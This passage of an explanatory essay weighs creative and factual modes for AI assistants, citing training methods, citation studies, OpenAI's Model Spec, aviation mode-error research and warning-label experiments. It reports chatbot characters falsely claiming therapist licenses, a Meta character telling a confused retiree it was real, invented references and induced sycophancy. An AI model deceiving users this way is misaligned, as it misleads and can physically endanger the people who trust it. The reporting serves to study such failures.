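The researchers had more success when they stopped choosing and improved the thinking itself. In their method, MARGO, the model answers each training question eight times, six times with thinking and twice without. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, apart from a tiny bonus for correct formatting. Training then compares each answer with the average of all eight. For a thinking answer with reward *R*, the comparison works out as

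*R* − *μ* = (*R* − *μ*ₜ) + ¼(*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₙ)

where *μ* is the expected average over all eight answers, *μ*ₜ the average with thinking and *μ*ₙ the average without. (Training also divides the result by the spread of the rewards.) The first term on the right is the usual comparison with other thinking answers. The second adds a penalty when thinking does worse than answering directly, and a bonus when it does better.

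Suppose the thinking answers to one question average −0.2 and the direct ones 0.6. The second term is then −0.2, so a wrong thinking answer scores −1 instead of −0.8, and a right one scores 1 instead of 1.2. This teaches the model to avoid reasoning that leads it away from what it already knew.

MARGO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over the six sets from 27.6 to 29.6 percent, and its score on SimpleQA-Verified from 4.6 to 9.0 percent. Ordinary training on the same questions, using only thinking answers, raised the average to 27.9 percent. MARGO's improvement doesn't require a switch or any decision by the user. But the model still failed on 91 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions, and changing how it thinks can't fix failures where it never learned the facts.

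### Switching on a search

A search switch can supply facts that the model never learned, so it ought to have the largest effect on questions like the novelist's. Recent studies of medical references suggest that the effect varies greatly with the tool and the request. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that all but one of the several assistants tested cited articles that don't exist, usually from the first reply. The exception was OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool that may take its citations from existing collections instead of generating them.

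The results are better in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of questions about heart disease. No tool invented references when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented 17 percent of its references. All of these came after the eleventh item on a list, and nine of the ten concerned a new and broad topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. Asking for a long list apparently leads the assistant to invent references once it has run out of real ones, so the novelist would do better to ask for three sources on laudanum than for twenty.

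Neither study compared one assistant with its search turned on and then off, so the differences could come from the models, the databases or the instructions. The supplement test also shows that search can replace invented claims with false ones that somebody else wrote. For example, search would correct the Victorian dose if it found a current prescribing guideline, but might confirm it if it found an enthusiast's page about Victorian remedies.

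For the dose question, the novelist should still turn on search first, because a link gives her something to check. Extra reasoning is worth trying and will probably help a little. A label such as "precise" is a reason to trust the answer only if the company says what the label changes and has measured the result.

### Drawing the line without a switch

Where a product has no creative or factual switch, the model has to infer from the conversation which kind of answer the user wants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company wants its models to do this. The *Model Spec* has some rules that neither users nor developers can override. The rest are defaults, which come in two strengths. Tone and style are weak defaults that may shift with the context, even if nobody asks. Truthfulness is one of the stronger defaults, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly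 drift based on vibes", and only an explicit instruction can override it.

This amounts to a mode separation in which factual mode is the default and the user has to declare fiction. It fits the novelist's problem well, up to a point. After forty exchanges involving a Victorian physician, the assistant may reasonably answer her in Victorian prose, since style can follow the context. But the dose it gives should be a modern one, because a long story is not an instruction to state something false.

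But the novelist did give an explicit instruction when she asked the assistant to play the physician. The rule protects her only if the model recognizes that her question falls outside that request. A rule about which instructions count doesn't determine when an instruction has ended, so either the model has to judge that or the novelist has to say the story is over.

The *Model Spec* also has a rule about creativity, which *SpecEval (2025)* reproduces. It encourages the assistant to take some risks in brainstorming, entertainment and artistic work, and to avoid the safest or most predictable option, but creativity "should not come at the expense of truthfulness". That clause rules out making an answer more interesting but less true when the user wanted information, such as inventing a fact about laudanum when asked for a surprising one. Read out of context, it would also forbid the physician's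 invented hospital, but the guidelines' example of made-up statistics for a satirical article shows that OpenAI doesn't intend this.

The arrangement is less transparent when a developer writes the instructions. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction to keep a change of factual stance visible, which works if the user wrote the instruction. But developers can also set a point of view, and the user of a role-play app may never see the prompt that assigns the model its role. OpenAI promises not to use such hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover other companies' apps.

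OpenAI presents the *Model Spec* partly as a target and concedes that its released models don't fully meet it. Training can lag behind a new rule, miss unusual situations or generalize incorrectly. The guidelines also cover only the model, not product features such as memory and custom instructions. OpenAI has published a set of tests and says its newer models comply better. That is evidence of general progress, but it doesn't show how the models behave when a user turns from a long role-play to a factual question.

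OpenAI has also experimented with dividing a single exchange into two parts. In research on "confessions" published in late 2025, the company trained a version of GPT-5 to give its answer and then, when asked, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model had no incentive to hide faults in the report. In tests that included hallucination, the model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and the training made its reports modestly more honest.

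A confession could warn the user after the model fabricates something, but it doesn't prevent the fabrication. The novelist can try a crude version by asking the assistant which medical claims in its last reply it made up, though an ordinary assistant may not have had the training that makes such a report more honest. Even with that training, a model can confess only to what it recognizes as a fault. It might report that it invented a guideline for effect, but if it treated her question as part of the story, it would have no reason to think the Victorian dose was wrong.

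## Whether users keep track of the mode

A switch or a declared mode protects the novelist only if she uses it correctly. She has to be in the factual mode when she asks about the dose, and remember which answers were fiction when she rereads the chat a week later. Pilots have a similar problem with cockpit automation, and research on their mistakes helps explain what could go wrong.

### Mode error

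A mode error happens when someone acts as if a device were in one state while it is in another. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. Some people get so tired of this that they go back to separate remotes, much as the novelist might keep separate chats for her book and her research.

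In 1981, when most research on mode error concerned simple devices such as word processors, the psychologist Donald Norman classified it as a basic type of human error. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, extended the idea to airliners. They stress that a mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes, so the designer is partly responsible.

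Their main example is a 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In that phase of flight, the selection also activated a mode that idled the engines and maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65 percent didn't realize the automation was controlling the engines' thrust. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was simply following standard procedure. Others could describe the active modes afterward but hadn't used that knowledge in time.

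Some pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. Sarter and Woods think they were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would know to act on a new target. The novelist relies on the same kind of understanding when she asks what dose is safe "today" without saying that the story is over.

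Her mistake may be harder to notice than a pilot's, because a Victorian dose and a modern one are both written as a number followed by a unit. If she makes the opposite mistake, asking for the next scene in factual mode, and gets a dry summary of Victorian medicine, she will notice at once. The mode errors she misses will therefore mostly be those that put invented material into factual answers.

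### People questioning an invented character

In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) observed what people do when a character gives them an unfounded answer. They used software that turns survey data into characters that companies can question to learn about their customers. Two characters, Linda and Mark, represented groups of respondents to a survey of 10,260 Americans about artificial intelligence. The 54 participants were mostly researchers and engineers, and 46 had used chatbots before. Their instructions explained that such characters are fictional depictions of real groups.

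Each participant chatted with one of the characters to answer seven questions about its views. One question asked how the character felt about using generative AI to write social media posts, but the survey had no data on this. Participants chose from "oppose", "not sure", "favor", "refuse" and "no answer", and only "no answer" was a correct response to that question.

The characters gave 28 participants a plausible but unfounded answer, and 16 of those participants then answered the question wrongly. In half of the 28 answers, the characters also admitted that the survey had no data on the topic. Readers can calculate how much difference that admission made from the published totals.

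| What the character's reply contained | Participants | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded answer, no admission | 14 | 11 |
| Unfounded answer and admission | 14 | 5 |
| Admission only | 25 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

People who saw an admission next to the unfounded answer made fewer than half as many mistakes as those who saw none. Kaate and colleagues did not assign the admissions at random, so the replies that contained them may also have been less convincing in other ways. The five people who still made mistakes may have missed the admission in a long reply, since several participants complained about the length of the answers.

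The result probably overstates how many people the characters deceived. Many of the unfounded answers cited survey findings on a neighboring topic, such as false information on social media, which is closer to evasion than to fabrication. Participants who chose "not sure" after a vague reply also counted as wrong, though that was a reasonable reading. On the other hand, participants could see from the list of options that there might be no answer, a reminder the novelist doesn't get.

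Kaate and colleagues found no sign that years of experience with chatbots protected people, but only 28 people received an unfounded answer, so the study could have detected only a strong effect. The experiment shows that people can know a speaker is fictional and still accept what it tells them about the real world. It doesn't test mode separation directly, because nobody in it switched between fiction and fact.

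### Characters that claimed to be real

In 2025, journalists and campaigners documented several chatbot characters that made false claims about themselves in products that displayed disclaimers. In April, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described therapist characters that users had built with Meta's AI Studio. One claimed a doctorate, more than ten years of experience and the license number LP94372. Most of the characters the journalist tested gave invented credentials when pressed.

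The Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), which more than twenty other groups signed, reports that Meta displayed the notice "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate" at the start of a chat. The notice disappeared once the first few messages had filled the screen. The character the campaigners tested later claimed to hold licenses in Washington, New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions.

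Character.AI, where users create and talk to characters, had a more specific disclaimer. Its most popular therapist character carried the notice "This is not a real person or licensed professional", but in smaller text than the character's description of itself as a licensed therapist. The notice also disappeared after the first exchanges. The character claimed to have worked in therapy since 1999. When the campaigners asked for its license number, it replied that a code of ethics prevented it from sharing one.

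They also built their own character and stated in its instructions that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed to have a North Carolina license and gave a number, which they could not find in the state's register.

The disclaimers were labels on the screen, so they couldn't stop the characters from making these claims. Whether they stopped anyone from believing the claims is unknown, because the testers already knew they were talking to software. In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State filed its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), asking a court to stop what it called the unlawful practice of medicine on Character.AI. The lawsuit may not settle the question either, because the law it relies on doesn't require proof that anyone was injured.

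In one case, a user did believe the character. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused at times. He exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta itself had created. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it told him it was and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later.

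His chat opened with the same notice about AI-generated messages, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type throughout, but its profile picture also had a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. When his daughter saw the messages, she recognized the character as an AI, either from the label or from what she already knew about such characters, but he had not.

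He had doubts and asked the right question, but the character's answer contradicted the label. According to Horwitz, Meta's internal rules did not forbid characters from claiming to be real people. Requiring truthful answers to sincere questions of this kind would have addressed the problem more directly than a larger label. But models don't follow such rules perfectly, as Diep found with the neurosurgeon persona.

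These reports show that such failures are possible and were easy to reproduce in 2025. 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* reports that the staff of four US senators replicated many of the journalist's results. But the reports can't show how often the failures happen, because the testers asked leading questions about credentials and journalists have little reason to write about characters that answer truthfully. Character.AI listed 46 million interactions for its most popular therapist character, but that figure doesn't measure how many false claims the character made or how many people believed them.

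### Experiments with warning labels

A disclaimer that stays on the screen might work better than one that disappears. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested persistent labels with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with GPT-4o. The researchers made the model sycophantic, or too ready to agree, by instructing it to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first banner identified the chatbot as an AI, the second added that it might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third included both messages and added that such agreement could harm their relationships and well-being.

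The table compares each banner with no banner, in standard deviations. "Performance trust" is trust in the chatbot's ability.

| Banner | Performance trust | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning about agreement | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning about agreement and harm | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The AI-only banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because most people already knew what it said. The more explicit warnings lowered trust slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

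The drop in performance trust was statistically significant and the drop in people's belief that they were right was not, but the two drops were almost the same size. Given the margin of error, the drop in that belief could be as large as about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. The explicit warnings may therefore have had a small effect on people's judgment, but a large one is very unlikely.

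Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucination are equally weak. Such a warning might help the novelist more, because she can look up a dose but can't look up whether she was right in an argument with a friend. But a banner that never changes doesn't help her tell the physician's lines from the factual answers. A mode label would be more informative because it would appear only on some replies, but the experiment did not include one.

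Disclaimers may also increase trust, though the evidence is slight. In a survey of 52 people, Todkar (2026, *The Transparency Trap*) found that some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. Researchers shouldn't rely on people's own reports of how a label affected them, however. In the same survey, participants who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who had seen one in bold.

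The admissions in Kaate and colleagues' experiment look more promising than any of these banners, although the evidence for them is weaker. They were part of the reply and addressed the participant's exact question. The novelist could do something similar by telling the assistant to begin every reply in character with the physician's name and every factual reply with "Outside the story". Unlike a banner, those words would stay with a passage she copied into her notes.

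### How many mode errors are too many

Since users will make some mode errors, separation is worthwhile only if its benefit on correctly placed questions outweighs the harm on misplaced ones. Let *f* be the rate of fabrication for factual questions asked in factual mode, *c* the rate for factual questions asked in creative mode and *u* the rate in an undivided assistant. If users ask a share *w* of their factual questions in the wrong mode, the overall rate with separate modes is (1 − *w*)*f* + *wc*. When *f* is lower than *c*, this is below *u* if

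*w* < (*u* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Nobody has measured all these rates for a real product, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that the fabrication rate is 10 percent in factual mode, 25 percent in creative mode and 15 percent in an undivided assistant. Separation then reduces fabrication only if users ask less than (15 − 10) / (25 − 10), or one third, of their factual questions in the wrong mode. The overall rate is 13 percent if they ask 20 percent of those questions in the wrong mode, and 17.5 percent if they ask half.

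The limit depends on how often the creative mode fabricates. If its fabrication rate is 40 percent instead of 25, separation helps only when users ask fewer than one question in six in the wrong mode. If the rate is 15 percent, the same as the undivided assistant's, these mistakes can at most cancel the benefit of separation.

The relevant value of *c* is the rate for questions that users ask in creative mode by mistake, which may be higher than the average for that mode. The novelist is most likely to forget to switch modes in the middle of a scene, when her question is about something in the story. Accuracy also fell the most in that situation in the chakra experiment.

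The formula also assumes that users check answers equally often with and without separate modes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the novelist checks half of the undivided assistant's answers and catches every fabrication in those she checks. She then believes fabrications in 7.5 percent of answers. If the label "factual mode" reassures her enough that she checks only a quarter of the answers there, she still believes fabrications in 7.5 percent, because three quarters of 10 percent is 7.5. The assistant is more accurate in factual mode, but she is no better informed, even though she never used the wrong mode.

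A product can reduce mode errors through its default setting, which many people never change, as Bing's usage figures suggest. If factual mode is the default, a factual question can reach the wrong mode only when the user has turned on creative mode and forgotten to turn it off. A creative mode that turned itself off after one reply would remove most of that risk, for the same reason that a shift key is safer than caps lock. It would suit someone who wants an occasional poem, but the novelist would have to turn it on forty times to play out her scene with the physician.

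### Detecting the mode automatically

Software could instead infer from each message whether the user wants fiction or fact. The novelist would no longer have to switch modes, but the software would sometimes guess wrong. The same formula applies, with *w* as the share of factual questions that the software treats as creative. If *w* is 5 percent, the invented rates used earlier give an overall fabrication rate of 10.75 percent, lower than the 13 percent for a user who asks one in five factual questions in creative mode.

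The software would also mistake some fiction for factual questions. Suppose a long role-play contains 1,000 messages, of which 100 are factual questions, and the software judges 95 percent of each kind correctly. It switches to factual mode for 95 of the factual questions, but it also interrupts the story 45 times by mistake, so about a third of its switches are wrong. A novelist whose characters keep asking the physician about doses might soon turn the feature off.

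Meta's response to the reports about therapists shows both kinds of error. By June 2025, according to 404 Media, characters responded to the words "licensed therapist" with a scripted statement that they were not licensed. A character called "Mafia CEO" gave the same reply and offered to talk through the user's feelings. A therapist character that the journalist had built still supplied a license number. Another said its provisional license had expired when asked why it no longer gave out a number.

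A trained classifier should do better than a trigger phrase, but it would still make mistakes, as PRISM's gate did in deciding when a persona would help. Sarter and Woods describe a similar difficulty with devices that block a user's mistakes. Where more than one action could be legitimate, the device has to infer the user's intent and understand the wider situation, or else question almost everything the user does.

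They also warn that modes are harder to follow when the system changes them on its own. Only five of the pilots in their simulator knew when to expect the indication that one such mode was available. An assistant that detects the mode should therefore show which one it chose with each reply, so that the novelist can correct it. When a message is ambiguous, it could ask what she means. For the dose question, it would only need to ask whether "today" means the physician's time or her own.
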